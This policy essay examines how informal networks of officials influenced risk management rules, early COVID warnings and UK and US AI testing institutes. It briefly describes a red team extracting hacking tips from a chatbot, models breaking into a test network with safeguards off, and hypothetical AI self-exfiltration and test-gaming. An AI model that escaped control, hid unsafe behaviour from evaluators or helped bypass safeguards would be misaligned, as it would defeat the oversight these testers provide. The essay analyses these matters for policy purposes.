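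The duty ended on 10 March 2026, when OMB replaced the circular and took ERM out of its title. OMB's *Management's Responsibility for Internal Control* (2026) still requires agencies to assess their controls every year, and they "should continue" to manage risk, but it lists ERM, risk councils and risk profiles under best practices. OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that earlier versions had deferred too much to outside bodies such as GAO. GAO told MeriTalk that it stood by its work.

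Guidehouse's *Adapting with agility to OMB's revised A-123 guidelines* reports that some agencies had built up inventories of risks without consistently checking whether their controls worked. The change might correct this. If the problem was common, the rule had led many agencies to document risks without making sure they were controlled.

When the budget office issued the 2016 circular, its controller, David Mader, hoped to make ERM a routine that future administrations would inherit, according to Government Executive's *White House to Agency Leaders* (2016). ERM remained compulsory for less than ten years. A circular needs no vote in Congress, so it is easier both to obtain and to cancel than a statute like the Plain Writing Act. The cancellation does allow a fair test of the network's work, because agencies that still draw up an honest risk profile in 2027, when nobody requires one, have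 presumably found it useful.

Officials who worry about advanced AI could use whatever risk profiles remain. A Treasury official, for example, could propose adding AI-enabled fraud without asking for new authority. But a risk profile covers threats to an agency's own objectives, so it would include an attack on the agency's computers, while a model that could help someone make a biological virus may not belong on any agency's profile.

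### The Red Dawn emails

The ERM duty already covered the health and homeland security departments when the coronavirus reached the United States in January 2020, but the early warnings that people remember came from an email chain titled "Red Dawn Rising".

ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save* gives the fullest account from the participants. The regulars included Carter Mecher, a physician at the Department of Veterans Affairs; James Lawler, a former White House official at a research institute in Nebraska; Eva Lee, a mathematician at Georgia Tech; and Jeffrey Duchin, the public health officer for Seattle. Duane Caneva, the chief medical officer of the Department of Homeland Security, added more recipients in mid-February. At various times the email chain reached 25 federal officials. Nobody had officially set up the group, and several of its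 best-informed members no longer worked for the government.

The dates below come from ABC News and from *Historically Unprepared*, a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

| 2020 | The email group | The government |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | | First confirmed American case |
| 28 January | Mecher writes that "this is going to be bad" | |
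| 31 January | | Public health emergency; limits on travel from China |
| 9 February | A Veterans Affairs official warns that the virus is deadlier than the 2009 flu, and that the US is a couple of weeks behind China | Senior officials receive the analysis; the strategy stays the same |
| 25 February | | A federal health official warns the public of disruption; the White House then tightens control of such briefings |
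| 28 February | Mecher writes that a cruise ship outbreak previews what hospitals will face | |
| 1 March | Duchin reports serious trouble in Seattle's hospitals | |
| 16 March | | First nationwide attempt to slow the spread inside the country |

Until March the government mainly tried to keep the virus out by screening travellers and tracing their contacts. The group thought this had already failed and wanted to slow the spread with measures such as closing schools and limiting gatherings. Its best evidence was the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan, where the virus infected 691 people in a little over two weeks. Many of them had no symptoms, and some had stayed in their cabins. In February Lawler told hospital executives to expect 480,000 American deaths without a clear and aggressive response. By November 2022 more than a million Americans had died.

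The warning of 9 February went to Caneva and to Robert Kadlec, the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness. Mitigation began 36 days later. Kadlec read at least some of the emails. When Lee described a woman without symptoms who had infected five relatives, Kadlec replied, "Eva is this true?!", and added that if so there was a huge hole in the screening. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, was copied in at least once but told ABC News that he "didn't pay that much attention". Dan Hanfling, a doctor in the group, said it was hard to know how much got through to the top.

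The emails changed what a few senior officials had heard of, but perhaps little else in Washington. They may have mattered more to Duchin, who had local responsibilities and could compare conditions in Seattle with what others on the chain were seeing. However, he did not say they changed any particular decision.

Official warnings fared no better than the informal ones, so informality probably does not explain the failure. In late January the deputy national security adviser, Matthew Pottinger, heard from Chinese scientists that the virus was spreading uncontrolled and that about half of those infected had no symptoms. He was told to think of the 1918 influenza pandemic instead of the much smaller 2003 SARS outbreak. President Trump learned of this immediately. The official who warned the public on 25 February was speaking for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had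 a duty to give such warnings. Neither warning changed the strategy, so a better-organised email list probably would not have changed it either.

The people who disagreed with the group also had evidence. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, recalled that his staff had traced about 850 contacts of the first dozen or so patients and found only two infections, both in spouses. He later said this may have lulled him. The CDC had tested fewer than 1,200 people by the end of February, so it was poorly placed to find cases it was not already looking for.

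Hindsight is the other difficulty. We know about these emails because the pandemic happened, and nobody reprints the chains about outbreaks that fizzled out. A leader who receives such a warning should act if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm that early action would prevent, exceeds the harm that acting would do. Suppose early action does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 30 units in a real pandemic. If the group's warnings are right one time in ten, acting prevents 3 units on average, so the leader should act. If they are right one time in fifty, it prevents only 0.6. An informal group usually keeps no record of its past warnings, so the leader cannot tell how often they are right.

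In response to the worry about losing credibility, Matthew Hepburn, an Army infectious disease expert on the chain, sensibly advised treating the virus as the next pandemic for now, because the government could always scale back later.

### The same experts with White House backing

Some members of the email group had helped write the country's pandemic plans over a decade earlier. In 2005, when a deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush became worried about pandemic influenza and asked for a national strategy. Mecher and Richard Hatchett, who was also on the 2020 email chain, worked on it at the White House.

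One of their problems was what a city could do in the months before a vaccine existed. Many public health experts doubted that closing schools and banning gatherings did much good. Mecher and Hatchett worked with the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch to compare what American cities had done in 1918. Philadelphia held a large parade after its first cases and waited about two weeks to close public places, while St Louis acted within days. Philadelphia's peak weekly death rate was about eight times that of St Louis. Among the cities they studied, those that used several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as the others.

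In February 2007 the CDC published guidance on what it called the early, targeted and layered use of such measures, including closing schools for up to three months in the most severe pandemics. This gave states and cities a federal document to plan from, which the CDC updated in 2017.

These experts had more influence in 2006 than in February 2020, although they had less information. The obvious difference is that in 2006 a president had asked them the question. The White House would have published some kind of pandemic plan without Mecher and Hatchett, and other researchers were already modelling school closures, but the two probably account for some of the plan's emphasis on acting early with several measures at once.

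Recommending school closures for a hypothetical pandemic is also much easier than closing schools next Monday. The guidance was for influenza, so in 2020 officials first had to accept that it applied to a different virus. Elizabeth Neumann, a homeland security official who was not on the email chain, told ABC News the administration did many of the things in its plans but was slow to start. The 2007 work may therefore have influenced what the government did in March 2020 more than the emails did.

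### Conditions for influence

The three efforts suggest that, to change a decision, a group might need a central office willing to listen, a finished product the office can adopt, and a trigger that makes the subject urgent.

| | ERM | Red Dawn emails | 2007 pandemic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive central office | Not in 2008; yes from 2013 | Some senior health officials, without the power to change the strategy | Yes, the White House had asked |
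| Finished product | Hardy's report and book | Guidance for influenza, plus raw analysis | The guidance itself |
| Trigger | Scandals, and a revision of internal control standards | The pandemic, which leaders recognised late | Fear of bird flu |
| Cost of saying yes | Staff time | Closed schools and lost income | Little until a pandemic came |

The successes differ from the failure most clearly in having a receptive office that could act on what it heard or persuade somebody who could. Webster took ERM to the budget office in 2008 and made no progress for years, but once officials there wanted it, they issued a new circular within about three years. In the email group's case, Caneva was receptive and Kadlec was at least paying attention, but neither could decide on national mitigation.

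A finished product seems helpful but not sufficient. Hardy's report gave Wetklow something to hand to his colleagues, although the full manual came only after the rule. The email group also had a product, the CDC's unused guidance, but the emails were mostly data, arguments and alarm. A two-page draft order for a named official to sign might have done better, but with the White House still committed to containment, it would more likely have gone unused too.

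Triggers are the least helpful condition for anyone trying to prevent a disaster. Tim Soltis, an Education Department official, said in 2015 that agency managers often became interested in ERM only after a scandal or a botched launch. The tax agency hired its first chief risk officer after a scandal over its treatment of conservative groups. These embarrassments left agencies time to improve. In 2020 the trigger was the harm itself, and by the time it was unmistakable, the best moment to act had passed. An AI model that copied itself out of its developer's systems could also be a trigger of this kind.

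How much risk and disruption leaders had to take on may explain as much as any of these conditions. The budget office could adopt ERM without making powerful enemies, while the email group was asking leaders to accept that containment had failed and to disrupt the whole country based on a forecast. With so few cases, nobody can separate this effect from that of a receptive office, because leaders are more receptive to ideas that involve little risk or disruption. For officials working on AI, though, the contrast suggests that success with an easy measure, such as a common checklist, is weak evidence that the same group could persuade leaders to make a difficult decision when it matters.

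### Quiet insider work on AI

In a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), defends what he calls invisible work, meaning private memos and conversations with the few people who make decisions. He says this makes up 70 percent of CeSIA's work and contrasts it with the outsider's methods of press coverage, open letters and public campaigns. He counts both staff of government institutions and the outside organisations that advise them as insiders, and he encourages readers to take jobs in government.

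Charbel describes two approaches to meeting officials. Visitors using the "bazooka" deliver their whole message at once because they may not get another chance. The "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with AI disasters. Weeks or months later, when the official has a question about the risks, they call the assistant because they know them, and the assistant has become a trusted adviser. Charbel thinks the bazooka can work on a parliament with hundreds of members but is dangerous in an executive where three or four connected people matter, because one bad meeting can end access to all of them.

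The ERM and coronavirus cases fit this surprisingly well. Hardy's report solved a problem that Wetklow already had, and he approached her. Lawler was proud that the Red Dawn emails were "raw and straight", which is closer to the bazooka. But an approach that takes months to build trust would have been useless in February 2020 unless the trust already existed.

Insider access is also easy to lose, as Charbel admits. It depends on who is in office and may end on election day, so an organisation that relies on it has a single point of failure. Tom Bossert, who was on the Red Dawn chain, was President Trump's homeland security adviser until 2018, but by 2020 he was sending his warnings from outside government. Career officials keep their jobs when ministers change, so they lose access less abruptly than advisers from nonprofits, but a new minister may not want to hear from them.

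Another criticism is that insiders mostly succeed with ideas that were already acceptable. Charbel measures his work partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI objects that officials cite whatever they were already comfortable with, so Charbel may be measuring how far he has adapted to them. Charbel's better examples are specific, such as adding questions about whistleblower protection and risk thresholds to an international questionnaire for AI companies. An outsider can check that the questions are there, but not whether somebody else would have proposed them.

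The most serious objection came from a commenter named Tom, who works on AI in France. He argued that invisible work has "no correction loop". A bad public report attracts critics, and its authors either fix it or lose some of their reputation, but a bad private memo may be seen only by its recipient, who may not know enough to notice the mistakes. Poor advice from one organisation could also discredit the others without their finding out why. Advisers have a reason to avoid raising anything unwelcome, because they want to be invited back. Tom wants insider work to continue, but with advisers being open about what they think and why, so that officials trust them for being right rather than convenient.

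This seems to me the strongest argument in the debate, and the pandemic work supports it. Critics could read the case for school closures before the CDC published its guidance in 2007. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, argued in a 2006 paper with colleagues that such measures had little evidence behind them and could do serious social harm. The White House could hear both sides. The Red Dawn members argued with one another, but apparently no one debated Redfield's tracing data and Mecher's cruise ship figures in front of the people making the decisions.

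An informal group of officials could correct some of its own errors by giving each warning a date, a probability and a statement of what would show it to be wrong, then checking the list every year with somebody who disagrees with the group. For example, a warning might give a 30 percent chance that a developer will report a model escaping its test environment within twelve months. After twenty such forecasts, a minister could see how often the group had been right, which nobody could have told Kadlec about the emails. But the list would also record the group's mistakes, and officials may not want to write those down in a government that has made dismissal easier.

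## What advanced AI requires that a network cannot supply

The earlier networks could all examine what they were worried about. Agencies on the Year 2000 committee could open their own software, the plain-language volunteers could read any government form, and the doctors on the coronavirus emails had infection figures from a cruise ship. But a handful of companies own the most capable AI models and decide who may use an unreleased model and on what terms. Officials who study AI risk can still copy much from the earlier groups, such as finding a host, spreading their organisers over several agencies and having a finished document ready for a central office, but none of that gets them access to an unreleased model.

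### What it takes to judge a model

Judging a claim about a dangerous ability can take up to six resources. Some require only an official's time, a sponsor could lend others, and some depend on a government's authority to sign agreements, create posts or set pay.

| Resource | A volunteer alone | With a sponsor | With formal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | All of it | Working hours to read it | Nothing extra |
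| Access to models | Released products, and models that anyone can download | Paid accounts and an approved computer | Unreleased models, and versions with the safeguards off |
| Computing power | A few rented chips | Time on an agency's machines | A reserved share of a national supercomputer |
| Security clearance | Only if the ordinary job already requires it | Support for an application, if the job justifies one | Posts that require it, and a right to see the relevant files |
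| Companies' confidential information | None | An occasional briefing | Agreements that protect it, or a legal power to demand it |
| Specialists' pay | None | A secondee whose employer keeps paying | Exemptions from normal pay scales |

Officials can learn more from public research than they could a few years ago, and they need no permission to read it. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an overview of its findings from two years of testing leading models. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the overview covers cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards.

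Volunteers can also download open-weight models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it and remove its safeguards. In internal tests in 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models, and it later measured smaller gaps in cyber ability. An official with a borrowed computer could therefore see roughly what the leading models could do some months earlier. AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the jumps that the best models made after February 2026.

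Released products are a poor substitute for the versions that testers use. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, an ordinary user can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the institute's red team, whose members simulate attackers, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Testing with the safeguards off shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed.

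Computing power can be scarce even for agencies with full authority, especially when a test involves secrets such as the design of nuclear weapons. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, bought 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work in 2025, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks, while commercial data centres had tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips.

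Pay probably explains less of the staffing gap between the British and American AI institutes than people assume. The British institute pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000 according to The New York Times. That is almost exactly the 2025 ceiling on the main US federal pay scale, $195,200 according to Mahmood, and well under half of what a median software engineer earns at an AI company. Yet the British institute has more than 100 technical staff, while the equivalent American centre had 20 to 30 employees in early 2026. The British institute faces weaker competition for staff because British technology salaries are lower, but its larger budget and better access to models probably matter too.

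### How Britain got its institute

In March 2023 a British white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. By November the country had an AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The published accounts mostly credit people close to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Matt Clifford was an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency and knew the heads of the leading AI companies. According to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024), he helped design a taskforce on AI safety that spring, modelled on the one that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The government announced it in April with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had just published an essay in the Financial Times warning of a race to build "God-like AI", and he became the taskforce's chair in June.

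Sunak's meeting at Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not prompt the creation of the taskforce, although The New York Times traces the institute to that meeting. The official note of the meeting, which the UK government (2023) published on 24 May, already mentions the taskforce and its £100 million. But the company heads did give the taskforce models to test. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by raising the risks, and got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release.

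Accounts of who persuaded whom rest on memories that may be unreliable. For example, TIME's sources recall Sunak asking why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration was not public until 30 May, so either Sunak had seen it early or the sources were merging two events.

The government also had an expert of its own, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join the science and technology department in April. When Hogarth arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only person with experience of frontier AI research in a department of about 1,500 civil servants, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth credits him with influencing many of the government's efforts on AI safety. Also in June, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips et al., 2023), a report for the former party leaders Tony Blair and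 William Hague, proposed a national laboratory for AI safety. James Phillips had been an adviser in Downing Street.

None of these people is the kind of official the optimistic argument describes. Clifford and Hogarth were investors, and a minister had recruited Rajkumar. Career officials appear in published accounts mainly after the decision. Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who had run his domestic private office and was known for recruiting and shaping teams, to direct the taskforce. Journalists tend to interview prominent people, so they may have missed a group of officials who did the preparatory work, but no published account seems to describe one.

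### What the prime minister's backing bought

The taskforce grew much faster than any of the informal groups. By its own count, its researchers' combined frontier AI experience rose from three years to over 50 in 11 weeks. This is a crude measure, since a dozen beginners could have more combined years than one veteran. Its later milestones are more convincing. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) reported that it had begun testing models before release after almost eight months, and AISI (2024) counted more than 30 technical researchers within about a year. AISI now lists £66 million a year in funding, priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and over £15 million for outside research.

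Recruitment was still hard. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the taskforce saw persuading leading researchers to join as its hardest challenge, because companies offered prestige and the chance to learn as well as money. Jade Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer, according to a TIME profile. Hogarth sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by 2026.

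The companies promised "early or priority access" but left most of the details open. British officials first asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. According to TIME, officials dropped the request when they realised a chat interface was enough for their tests, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

The institute still had to worry about companies watching its tests. A company that knew the questions could train its model to hide unsafe behaviour when asked them. The companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. An official using an ordinary account gets neither protection.

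Even so, the institute lacks some of what it needs to judge a model. It has no regulatory power, so companies can end its access. Its website claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how companies train the leading models. Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards but keep their training methods secret. TIME's main criticism in 2025 was that the institute had not proved that its testing made AI safer, partly because it often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. TIME also reported that officials thought it better to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them.

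### A test no informal group could have run

The institute's recent work on hacking shows what access makes possible. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find.

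From 10 to 13 November the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. The model broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models found ways into the network that its designers had not planted.

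The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a company whose security staff were watching. But it is strong evidence that abilities rose quickly during 2026, and it supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. Without the institute, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI alone for that rating.

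At the median prices, the test's 23 successful runs cost roughly $7,000 in model usage, which an enthusiastic agency could cover from a training budget. But a volunteer group would have lacked the months of specialist work the test required, and OpenAI would have had no reason to give it an unreleased model with the safeguards off.

### The American centre

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and after Trump's order of September 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella,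 2026) reports that Trump has called anyone who avoids the term "super intelligence" an enemy, so staff would be unwise to resist the new name.

The centre has no statutory mandate. According to Mahmood, its duties come from an announcement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and from the White House's AI Action Plan. Mahmood counts 15 tasks in the plan alone, from evaluating models for chemical and biological risks to helping organise hackathons. He calculates that the centre had received $30 million by March 2026. It now gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

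The leadership of the US AI testing centre changed repeatedly in 2026. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to the technology news site The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

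Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. The centre could gain funding and still lose some of its independence.

Congress may write the centre into law. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre has unusually broad support. OpenAI has asked for more money for it, and Mahmood, who wants Congress to bar it from diversity work, recommends $50 million to $100 million a year. A company may support the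 centre because it wants competent testing, but also because it prefers a friendly federal tester to a strict regulator.

A statute would probably help the American centre, but the lack of one doesn't explain why Britain's institute has done better, because ministers created that without an act of Parliament too. The British institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024 and a change of name, apparently because both governments wanted it. Stix (2021) argued in *Foundations for the Future* that new AI institutions would be hard to change once set up, so early choices about their design would last. The American centre has had three names in about three years, which suggests that this is much less true of a body that exists by order rather than by statute.

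The centre's troubles also affect officials elsewhere who study AI on their own, because they depend on public research. Much of the best evidence about unreleased models comes from the few organisations with access to them. When the centre stopped publishing, every volunteer in the federal government lost a source that a network without such access cannot replace.

### What informal experts can still do

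A testing institute cannot visit every department, and most departments have nobody who can interpret its results. Suppose the transport department's head of security reads that an AI broke into a hardened network in five hours. A colleague who had studied AI in the evenings could explain that this was the fastest run and the typical one took three times as long, that nobody was defending the simulated network, and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that ordinary users face. They might then advise the department to test whether its own monitoring would notice an intruder within a few hours. The colleague would need only the published paper and some knowledge of how such tests work to give this useful advice.

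Informal experts can also brief senior officials before a crisis. Stix points out that governments facing an unexpected change often turn to existing institutions and laws, because building new ones takes longer. An official who knows both AI and the department's existing powers could prepare a two-page note on which office could act if a developer lost control of a model. A newly arrived machine-learning researcher would need help to write that note.

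There is less evidence that self-taught officials help to staff new institutes. Some officials who already worked on AI did move into the British and American institutes. Adam Beaumont, who was the British institute's interim director, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, had worked on President Biden's 2023 order on AI at the White House. Its first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had led NIST's work on a framework for managing AI risks. But AI was already part of their jobs, and Congress had told NIST to write the framework. Their careers show that a new body benefits from people who know both AI and government, but not that officials develop this expertise unprompted.

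The institutes could ask each former civil servant on their staff when they began studying advanced AI and whether anyone had asked them to. If a third had started on their own, informal learning would look like a useful source of expertise. If almost none had, governments should spend their money on recruiting outsiders.

### Outsiders on loan

Governments can also bring in people who are already experts. Yarin Gal became the British taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, agreed to join it on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost with those employers.

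The largest such programme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025. Each cohort has 1,000 fellows, who spend one to two years in technical jobs at federal agencies. Most large agencies take teams of about 30 to 40. Over 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, according to Mahmood. Most of the fellows will presumably build or buy technology rather than study its dangers, so the headline number is weak evidence of expertise in AI risk.

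Other programmes are smaller or less direct. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed several thousand scientists in government since 1973, few of them AI specialists. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with expertise in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. ML4Good runs short training courses for people who want to work on AI safety. By its founder's count, about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, including some at the British institute and the European Union's AI Office. Many might have found such jobs without the course, since they already wanted to work in the field when they applied.

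An agency with 30 fellows on loan who stay for 18 months on average must find 20 replacements a year. An informal network would be a good way for permanent officials to learn what the fellows know before they leave. The Tech Force may make this harder, because managers from private industry rather than career officials will supervise its fellows.

Fellowships also raise concerns about their funders' influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was financing Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics argued that the foundation was using its money to steer Washington towards a focus on speculative catastrophes and towards rules that would favour the largest AI companies. Horizon denied that it promoted particular policies.

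The concern seems fair even if every fellow is honest, because a funder that chooses people who worry about loss of control will spread that worry through government offices without instructing anyone. But AI companies can influence governments the same way. One of Mahmood's proposals would let specialists serve up to 130 days a year in government without leaving their private jobs, so a company's engineer could spend the summer advising the Pentagon on products like those their employer sells. Agencies can reduce the danger by publishing who pays each fellow and keeping fellows away from decisions that affect their funder or employer. They also need at least one permanent official who can tell when the advice is slanted, and an official who learned about AI risk independently would suit that role well.

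### The mismatch of pace

The plain-language volunteers worked for about 15 years before they got a law, and the risk managers needed eight to get a rule. AI changes much faster. The institute tracks how long the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Nobody yet knows whether the faster pace will last.

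Suppose a group of officials needs two years to learn the subject, get to know one another and find a host. If a model can do one hour of hacking work when they start, and that amount doubles every eight months, it would reach eight hours by the time they are ready. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it would reach 34 hours, most of a working week. Such trends can slow, but the officials would be unwise to plan on it.

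The test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. A network that met one day a month would have had about a 13 percent chance of meeting during the test. Even the institute is struggling to keep up. Its director, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer. On their first attempt, the models solved a network that had taken five months to build.

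Some knowledge lasts longer than a test result. The institute's November 2025 estimate was out of date within three months, but next year it will still be worth asking whether testers turned the safeguards off, how many attempts they made and whether anyone was defending the target network. It will also still be useful to know which office can order a cloud company to act and which of a minister's advisers reads long memos. An official with a few spare hours a week should learn these things first and leave the latest scores to full-time model testers.
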